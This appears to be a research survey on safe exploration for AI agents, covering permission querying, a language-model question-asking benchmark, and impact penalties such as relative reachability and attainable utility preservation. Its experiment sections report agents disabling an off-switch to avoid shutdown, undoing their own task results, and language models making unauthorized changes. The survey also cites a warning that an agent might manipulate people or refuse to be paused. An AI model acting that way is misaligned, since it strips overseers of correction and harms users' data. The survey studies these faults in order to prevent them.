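
### Choosing what to ask about

The mentor in these models answers only one question, "What would you do here?" In practice, an agent can ask about particular facts or permissions, and some of the answers would not change its plan.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot sorts the features of the office into those it may change, those it may not, and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user gives permission.

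The robot first works out which questions could matter. For each combination of answers, it finds the best route it would be allowed to take. A feature is relevant if at least one of these routes would change it. In the example, the carpet, one door and two boxes are relevant, but a third box and another door are not.

The robot can then ask one question about a limited number of features, k. For each possible question, it finds the set of permissions under which that question would fall furthest short of the best alternative question. It asks the question whose worst shortfall is smallest, which applies the minimax regret rule to questions instead of actions.

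A storage agent could use the same method. Suppose it can follow only one of these plans and may ask about two of the changes involved:

- Delete an old volume and shut down the idle machine that used it (worth 10).
- Delete the volume only (worth 8).
- Move old log files to cheaper storage (worth 9).

Without permission for any plan, the agent does nothing, which is worth 0.

| Ask about | Worst case | Largest regret |
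|---|---|---:|
| Volume and machine | The owner would allow only the log files | 9 |
| Machine and log files | The owner would allow the volume and the machine, but not the log files | 10 |
| Volume and log files | The owner would allow the volume and the machine, but not the log files | 2 |

Asking about the volume and the log files is better than asking about both parts of the best plan, because it covers two separate plans. If the agent asks only about the best plan and the owner refuses, it has nothing left to try. The agent gives up at most 2 units by not asking about the machine.

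Zhang and colleagues compared their minimax-regret method with random questions and with a greedy method, which builds its question around the most valuable plans. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten randomly placed carpets, the greedy method did well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, and even random questions did well when it could ask about nearly every relevant one. The minimax-regret method had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. It also had lower average regret than the greedy method, unless the user was almost certain to refuse or almost certain to agree.

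An agent needs to ask fewer questions about changes it can reverse. If the robot can close a door behind it, asking whether the door may stay open would save it only the step of closing it, so it is better off asking about the carpet. Similarly, a storage agent that can easily restore a setting gains little by asking whether it may leave the setting changed.

The calculations can become very slow when there are many relevant features, and the agent needs a complete model of its environment. A rough approximation is still safe, because it affects only which question the agent asks, and the agent still treats unknown features as forbidden. But this protects only listed features. If nobody listed "other teams' backups" as something the agent might affect, the agent won't ask about them or avoid affecting them.

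The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers a robot that has no safe plan and tries to find one, or show that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In the paper's example, the robot has two routes, one needing permissions 1 and 2 and the other needing permissions 1 and 3. The chances of getting permissions 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 60% and 60%, respectively.

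A robot that first asks for the permission it is most likely to get needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking for permission 1 first lowers the average to 1.7, because both routes depend on that permission and a refusal ends the search. An agent with several ways to free up storage should first ask for any permission that all of them need, such as permission to stop the database for a few minutes.

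### How well language models choose questions

These methods calculate the value of a question from an explicit model, which a language model usually doesn't have. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find the useful questions without one. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and some incomplete records. An operator knows facts that are missing from both, but reveals them only when the agent asks about a specific object, as in "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?"

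The benchmark values each hidden fact by the regret of not knowing it. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact h is

Δ(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

Δ(h) is the smallest worst-case loss that the agent can guarantee without finding out whether h is true. If the same plan is best whether h is true or false, Δ(h) is zero and asking about h does not help the agent decide.

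A fact can matter to the user without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so learning it has zero value once the agent knows the other facts. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, and learning it has a value of 0.093.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about planning shared rides, one vehicle has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. Knowing this is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. Knowing that rides are limited to 25 minutes is worth 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second.

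Many of the useful facts have a "twin", which is a similar fact about another object but doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that merely asks a lot of questions will discover useful facts and their twins at about the same rate.

To make the simulated operator realistic, Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. They then adjusted a simulated operator to behave more like the people and used it to test four models.

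| Model | Questions per task | First plans that couldn't be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss with all facts supplied | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

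The models planned much better when they had all the facts from the start, so most of the loss came from missing information. Three of them learned a slightly larger share of the useful facts than of the twins, but each model's 95% intervals for the two shares overlap, so part of the difference could be chance. The preference for useful facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

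The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which helped all four models. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 with revisions. An agent that deletes the wrong volume cannot undo the deletion by revising its plan, so the first plan better indicates how these models would handle irreversible actions.

The scores come from a single run of each task, and Tang and colleagues describe the work as ongoing. The operator's rules also make the tasks harder than some real conversations, because a helpful colleague might well answer "Is there anything else I should know?"

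Δ(h) also does not depend on how likely a fact is. A one-in-a-billion possibility can have the same Δ(h) as an even chance, so an agent that ranked its questions by Δ(h) might bother people about things that almost never happen. When the agent has reasonable probabilities, it can instead calculate what an answer is worth on average.

### How much a question may cost

For the storage volume, suppose asking the owner costs c units and always produces a correct answer. The expected value of asking is then

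0.995 × 10 − c = 9.95 − c

Archiving is worth 7.86, so asking is better only if its penalty, c, is below 2.09. Deleting is worth 4.95, so asking is better than deleting if c is below 5.00. With c assumed to be 3, the agent should archive the volume if it can make a copy and ask if it can't.

The limit depends on the probability that the data is live.

| Probability of live data | Best option without asking | Most that asking may cost |
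|---:|---|---:|
| 0.05% | Delete | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | Archive | 2.09 |
| 5% | Archive | 2.90 |
| 30% | Leave | 7.00 |
| 50% | Leave | 5.00 |
| 90% | Leave | 1.00 |

Asking is worth most when the probability is close to 30%. At 90%, the owner would probably tell the agent to leave the volume alone, which it would do without asking. At 0.05%, deletion is almost always right, so the agent has little reason to ask. The probability could be this low if the owner had already approved many similar deletions. Under minimax regret, the agent would ask whenever c is below 10, whatever the probabilities, because the next smallest maximum regret is 10, from leaving the volume.

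The owner might not reply. If the chance of a reply is r and the agent archives the volume when it hears nothing, asking is worth 7.86 + 2.09r − c, where c is the value lost by asking. With a 50% chance of a reply, asking beats archiving only if c is less than about 1.05 units.

Asking about several volumes in one message can make the question worthwhile. Suppose the interruption carries a penalty of 2.5 units and each volume on the list adds 0.5, so a question about one volume still has a penalty of 3. With two volumes, the penalty falls to 1.75 per volume, which is below the limit of 2.09. With ten, it falls to 0.75, and asking is worth 9.20 per volume.

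A long list may also make the owner less careful, a problem also seen with approval prompts in deployed software. If the owner wrongly approves the deletion of a live volume with probability w, the value of asking falls by 5w. For the list of ten, archiving is the better choice once w exceeds about 0.27. The agent could lower w by stating what it knows about each volume, such as who created it and when a machine last used it, and putting the doubtful ones first.

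## Penalising the loss of reachable states

The office robot that asks before dirtying a carpet protects only the features somebody has listed. No designer can list everything an agent should leave alone, so some AI safety researchers have tried to measure how much an agent changes the world overall and subtract that amount from its reward during training. This *impact penalty* is meant to discourage side effects (changes the task did not call for), including ones nobody foresaw.

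### A penalty instead of a ban

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the deviation of the current state from a baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline and the measure of deviation, and a poor choice of either gives the agent bad incentives.

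Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show why a penalty can work better than a ban on irreversible actions. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and the shortest path would break a vase. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. A ban would save the vase but also rule out the omelette, however valuable it was.

With a penalty, the agent can weigh the damage against the task. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase or the eggs is 10, walking around the vase reduces the reward by 2, and the omelette is worth 50. The agent will walk around the vase and break the eggs. If β were less than a fifth as large, it would break the vase, and if β were more than five times as large, it would not make the omelette.

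A ban is still better than a penalty when the designer knows exactly what must never happen. For example, an operator who knows that one volume holds the payroll records should forbid the agent to delete it.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes things. Otherwise, it also penalises the agent for irreversible changes that people or natural processes cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. This fault is known as interference.

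Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated world called Sushi to test whether a penalty makes an agent prevent irreversible events that it didn't cause. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. When the baseline is the starting state, some penalties lead the agent to knock the sushi off, because eating it is irreversible. An agent that manages storage could similarly block a scheduled job that erases former customers' records, even if privacy law requires the erasure.

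The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the agent's reason to interfere, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good result of its own task.

In the Vase world, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent receives a penalty at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. For the same reason, an agent told to rescue a volume from scheduled deletion might rescue the volume and then delete it.

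*Stepwise inaction* compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. The agent gains nothing by putting the vase back, because it has already received the penalty for removing it.

Stepwise inaction alone misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the agent doing nothing further from both the current state and the baseline, and compare the two futures. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the penalty then applies when it schedules the deletion.

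Rollouts have their own weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a trip to a shop. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent saves a step and leaves it open.

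The 2020 paper recommends returning to a baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, the designer would reward every state in which the task remains done, such as each step at which the rescued vase is intact.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a continuing reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. The reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it continues after the task is finished. Many tasks also have no clear finishing point. They conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem, because a good baseline would have to let the agent close the door but not put the vase back on the belt.

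### Measuring what was lost

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If the agent can't reach y, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, asks how hard it is to reach the baseline state s′ from the current state s:

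d = 1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* instead looks at every possible state x. It averages how much harder each one has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. The maximum means that only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach doesn't cancel out one that has become harder.

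Suppose an agent looks after three files that have no backup. Each file either exists or is gone, so there are eight possible states. At first all eight are reachable, because the agent can delete any combination of files. Each deletion halves the number of reachable states. The table uses γᵣ = 1 and compares each result with leaving all three files alone.

| Files deleted | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
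|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Under unreachability, an agent that must delete one file for its task has no reason to spare the other two, since the penalty is already at its maximum. Relative reachability gives it a reason, but one that weakens quickly. Deleting k files gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so each deletion adds half as much as the one before. If the agent had a hundred files and its task required deleting ten, the penalty would already be about 0.999, and deleting the other ninety would add less than 0.001.

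Relative reachability can also detect when one loss replaces another. Suppose file A would have disappeared anyway, but the agent saves A and destroys B. Four states are reachable in either case, so counting them would show no change. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25, because the two states with B but without A are no longer reachable.

Every state counts equally, so the penalty for deleting the payroll file is 0.5, the same as for deleting a temporary log. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. If the four states with the payroll file had three times the weight of the others, the penalty for deleting that file would rise to 0.75, but the penalty for deleting the log would stay at 0.5. To lower the log's penalty, someone would have to specify that the log doesn't matter, and this method was supposed to avoid that kind of listing.

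Lindner and colleagues give an example of how badly a measure can go wrong if it ignores the value of a change. An agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

### Applying the penalty to the storage volume

An impact penalty is most useful when the designer has left some harm out of the reward. Suppose the storage agent's reward covers the space it frees and its own effort, but not the loss of live data. Deleting is then worth 10, archiving 8, asking 6.95 on average and leaving the data alone 0, so without a penalty the agent deletes.

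Deleting the volume makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty for deletion is 0.5β. If restoring the archive copy counts as a return to the earlier state, archiving has no penalty when γᵣ = 1, and the agent switches to archiving once β exceeds 4.

But a restored volume has a new identifier. If the description of a state includes identifiers, archiving also makes the old states unreachable and gets a penalty of 0.5β. The agent then deletes every volume if β is below 20 and leaves every volume alone if β is above 20, so no value of β makes it archive.

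Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it step by step may often go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

In this example, asking the owner is not the best option for any value of β. Deleting with the owner's approval makes the same states unreachable as deleting without it, so approval doesn't reduce the penalty.

### The gridworld experiments

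The 2018 experiments used tabular Q-learning agents, which keep a separate value for every action in every state. Each agent trained in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues scored behavior from 0 (the fault being tested for) to 1 (the desired behavior) and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agents never saw these scores.

Krakovna and colleagues tested two other worlds besides Sushi and Vase. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest way past is to push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but keeps it movable. In the off-switch world, a switch ends the run before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch.

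The table shows which penalties avoided the fault in each world. For relative reachability, it covers the version that counts only losses.

| Measure and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, inaction | Yes | Only if γᵣ = 1 | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
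| Relative reachability, starting state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Yes | Only if γᵣ = 1 | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

Relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline passed all three tests it was evaluated on. Attainable utility, a more general measure that replaces states with goals, did equally well with the same baseline.

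Unreachability with the starting state as the baseline passed the Sushi test only because the agent can't return to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices. In Box, both ways of moving the box are irreversible, because after pushing it to the right the agent is on the other side and can't get back to where it was. The penalty is therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent takes the shortcut.

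Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, but 0 in Box. Sushi and Vase therefore mainly test whether a penalty creates new faults. Of these three worlds, only Box shows a penalty preventing damage the agent would otherwise have done.

The off-switch result is worrying because relative reachability with the inaction baseline led the agent to disable the switch. It probably did so because a stopped agent can't reach anything, so staying on counts as a gain, and gains carry no penalty. Penalising gains as well as losses stopped the agent from disabling the switch, but it also caused offsetting in the Vase world with the same baseline, and it can discourage an agent from improving anything. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test stepwise inaction here because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a world without chance events.

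For each penalty and world, the experimenters tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average hidden score over the last 100 training runs. A designer who could score behavior that well would hardly need an impact penalty. The results show that a suitable β existed in these worlds, but not that a designer could find it without seeing those scores.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

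Both inaction baselines treat the no-op as an acceptable default, but an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that stepwise inaction would then let the agent spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it applies only to driving, so a designer would need a different default for each task.

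The same problem can arise when a storage agent is halfway through moving a database. If stopping at that point would corrupt the data, the baseline already includes the corruption, so the agent can carelessly lose some records without penalty.

Rollouts can also make a safe plan look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent jumps, the rollout assumes the agent does nothing afterwards, not even prepare to land. An agent that pauses a backup service for a minute might likewise be penalised as though it would never restart the service.

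The penalty also gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that it didn't cause. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a gridworld based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. Its penalty measured how much each action reduced the agent's prospects under randomly chosen rewards, relative to a stepwise inaction baseline.

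In the basic version of the task, agents with this penalty left 99.7% of vats intact and rescued the trapped person only 0.3% of the time. Agents without it rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat stood on the shortest path to their goal. Adding a reward for improving the other person's prospects, while keeping the penalty, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. On this view, a harm that would have happened anyway isn't a side effect of the agent's actions. This definition is reasonable, but it means an operator who wants the agent to prevent accidents has to reward it for doing so.

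### Reversible harm and overly detailed states

With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability does not penalise effects the agent can undo. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh note in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that an agent penalised only for irreversible effects may repeat reversible harms indefinitely. A storage agent could take a customer's website offline for an hour every night without penalty, as long as it could always bring the site back.

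A γᵣ below 1 gives such actions a small penalty because they make the earlier state further away. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state loses about 1% of its reachability when it becomes one step further away. This loss depends on how long the agent needs to restore the website, not on how much the outage harms the customer. The experiments also showed that discounting can bring back offsetting under the inaction baseline.

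An overly detailed description of the world causes the opposite problem. Almost any command on a real computer adds a line to a log. If a state includes the exact contents of every log, and the agent can't erase log entries, even a harmless command puts nearly every earlier state out of reach. The agent would receive close to the maximum penalty for almost anything it did.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments, where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. The agent does nothing if the penalty is strong and may cause real damage if it is weak. Describing the world in broader terms helps, but someone has to decide which details to leave out. The 2018 paper suggests a partial remedy of giving the agent credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Like the methods for learning from a mentor, this needs a good measure of similarity.

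### Larger worlds

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other state. Even twenty files, each either present or deleted, give about a million states and over a trillion pairs of states.

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, where each task is to reach a particular state. To prevent interference, the bonus gives the agent full credit if it could do each task at least as well as an agent that had done nothing. If the environment has no chance events, the bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The agent can estimate the bonus from a sample of ten tasks at a time.

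Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus in a puzzle where an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The exact method avoided all side effects with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated the bonus could handle both puzzles and prevented most of the side effects. It averaged 0.53 per run with two boxes and 1.04 with three, compared with 2 and 3 for agents without the bonus.

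SafeLife is a larger test environment in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. According to Burden and colleagues, it measures side effects by simulating 1,000 further steps after the agent finishes, doing the same for a world without the agent, and comparing where the cells end up. This method doesn't use reachability, so it avoids comparing every pair of states. But it requires a simulator that can run the world forward, which the operator of a live database rarely has.

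### Replacements proposed in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly replaces relative reachability instead of scaling it up. *Learning to Undo* subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is a learned estimate of an action's reversibility and λ sets the penalty's strength. This needs one estimate per action instead of one for each pair of states, though the method still stores them in a table. The penalty can't exceed λ whether the agent destroys one file or a thousand, which is the same weakness that unreachability has. In Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, agents using this method also got trapped as escape became harder.

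*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the general form of an impact penalty to language-model agents. The method uses scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent works.

Other researchers question whose options the penalty should protect. An agent could move a company's files to storage that only the agent can open. It could still reach every earlier state, so it would pay almost nothing, although the company would have lost its files. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure what people can achieve. They define a person's power as

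log₂ Σ C²

C is the discounted probability that the person attains a particular goal, and the sum runs over all the goals they might have. The agent needs a model of how the person would act on each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals the person actually has.

In the example of the three files, suppose each of the eight states is a possible goal, and the owner can bring about any state that is still reachable. Ignoring delays, the owner's power starts at 3 bits and falls by one bit with each deletion, to 0. With more files, the hundredth deletion would therefore reduce the owner's power as much as the first, whereas under relative reachability it would add almost nothing to the penalty.

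Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation to a companion paper. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a gridworld experiment and warned that an agent built this way might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026) proposes a filter, built from logs of past activity, that keeps an agent's probability of reaching an unsafe outcome during a task below a chosen limit. The filter doesn't depend on which language model controls the agent, so an operator could keep it when the model changes. But someone has to define which outcomes are unsafe, so it isn't designed to catch harms that nobody listed.

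*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counts a change as a damaging side effect if the user's request didn't authorize it. Eleven leading language models caused such damage in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. By this standard, sending an email to the wrong person is a side effect, but deleting a volume with the owner's approval is not.

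## Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability gives every possible state the same weight, although an operator cares about very few of them. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses goals instead of states. It penalises an action according to how much it changes the reward the agent could earn if it had a different goal.

### A reward that designers will correct

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will rarely get a reward right the first time. They model design as a game with several rounds. In each round, the designers write a reward, the agent follows the best policy for it, and the designers see what went wrong and correct the reward. The agent then continues from the world as its earlier actions left it. The aim is low regret over the whole game, with regret defined as the total shortfall in reward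 for the goal the designers intended.

Suppose a storage agent's first reward counts only the gigabytes it frees. After a week, the designers notice the omission and add a reward for keeping customers' records available. The correction works with little loss if the agent has been archiving old volumes, but if it has been deleting them, no policy can bring the records back.

In the first round, the agent doesn't know what the corrected goal will be. Turner and colleagues argue that it can still protect its ability to pursue that goal, because the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. Breaking a factory machine, for example, makes it harder to achieve any goal that requires the machine. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the corrected goal, even if that goal isn't in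 the range.

### The penalty and how an agent learns it

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the no-op. The penalty adds up the changes across all the goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

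R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty is divided by the scale, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number doesn't change the result. This version of the scale requires these rewards to be positive. If they aren't, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at the current step, so the agent has no reason to undo its own good work later, a behavior called offsetting.

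An agent can learn all these values from the same experience. After each step from state s to state s′, it updates the Q-function for every auxiliary goal, and the one for R_AUP, with the ordinary Q-learning rule:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[Rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate. Turner and colleagues prove that the values converge under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The agent needs only one Q-function per goal, whereas relative reachability compares every pair of states.

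### The volume with four auxiliary goals

The attainable values below are invented. Archiving lowers the second value more than the first because the restored volume has a new identifier, which the program would have to look up.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete | Archive, then delete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supply the volume's data on request | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Run a program that uses the volume | 10 | 0 | 8 |
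| Keep disk space free | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Answer support tickets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total change (penalty) | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| Penalty divided by scale (40) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Suppose the task reward is 1 for deleting and 0.8 for archiving, and the designer has forgotten to include the loss of live data. Deleting is then worth 1 − 0.55λ and archiving is worth 0.8 − 0.10λ. Archiving wins if

λ > 0.2 / 0.45 ≈ 0.44

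Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent stops working once λ exceeds 8. It archives for any λ between 0.44 and 8, so the designer does not need to set λ precisely. Under relative reachability, by contrast, no penalty strength made the agent archive if the state description included the volume's identifier.

This calculation doesn't use the probability that the data is live. With λ at 1, the agent archives whether that probability is one in a million or 50%. In the original payoff table, deleting is better than archiving at one in a million, and leaving the volume alone is better than archiving at 50% (0 against −6). AUP is therefore most useful to a designer who doesn't know the probability or hasn't thought of the loss. A designer with good estimates of the probability and the loss should include them in the task reward.

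### Tests in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, each built around one fault:

- In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent should avoid bumping into them.
- In Correction, an off-switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps.
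- In Offset, the agent earns its reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and should not put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. None of the goals was specifically about crates, people or vases. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

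| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, model-free | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
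| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Correction environment shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Disabling the off-switch counts as a gain in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, so relative reachability and the version of AUP that counts only losses both fail to prevent it. AUP normally uses the absolute value of the change, so a gain is penalised as much as a loss of the same size, and the agent accepts shutdown.

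The model-free version, which learns Q-values but doesn't simulate the future, fails Correction for a different reason. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing gives γ/(1 − γ), which is almost as much, because the Q-value assumes that the agent will pursue this goal from the next step onwards and can still disable the switch then. The penalty for this goal is the difference between the two values, which is 1 whatever γ is. With the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments, it should have been 250.

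Because of the same gap, a storage agent could schedule a deletion for later with almost no penalty. The full version of AUP fixes this with inaction rollouts, which simulate several steps of doing nothing and then compare the attainable values.

The only agent to pass all five tests had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. The relative reachability agent had the same advantages, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed if it had used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring the ability to pursue goals instead of the ability to reach states.

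In Options, five random goals were enough to protect the crate, so the number of goals mattered less than one might expect. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were mostly unrelated to its ability to pursue another, a designer would need a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) tested more directly whether AUP helps when the designers correct the goal, in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They let agents act for ten steps on the original reward, then switched them to one of 1,000 random goals and added up what each agent would earn for that goal over the whole period. The AUP agent did better than an agent with no penalty on 78% of the goals in Options, but only 49% in Damage. It did better on average in both worlds because its wins were larger than its losses. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain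 why Damage was different.

The AUP agent did much better than the other agent in both worlds when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect. When the true goal was the exact opposite, it did only slightly worse, because it could still cause the "damage" once someone asked for it, which is the flexibility a designer wants in the first round.

### SafeLife

SafeLife, the test environment of growing and dying cell patterns, has billions of states, compared with a few dozen in the gridworlds. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks whose reward ignored the green cells. Their side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. An agent that left the green cells alone scored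 0, and each disturbed pattern added about 4.

A random reward for every state would be almost impossible to learn in a world this large, so the method builds a single auxiliary goal in stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, reduces each recorded view to one number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
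3. The agent spends a million steps learning how to collect this reward.
4. The agent trains on the real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing the auxiliary value. λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes strong.

The goal has no obvious meaning, and nobody chose it to protect green cells. The table compares the results with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

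| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---:|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
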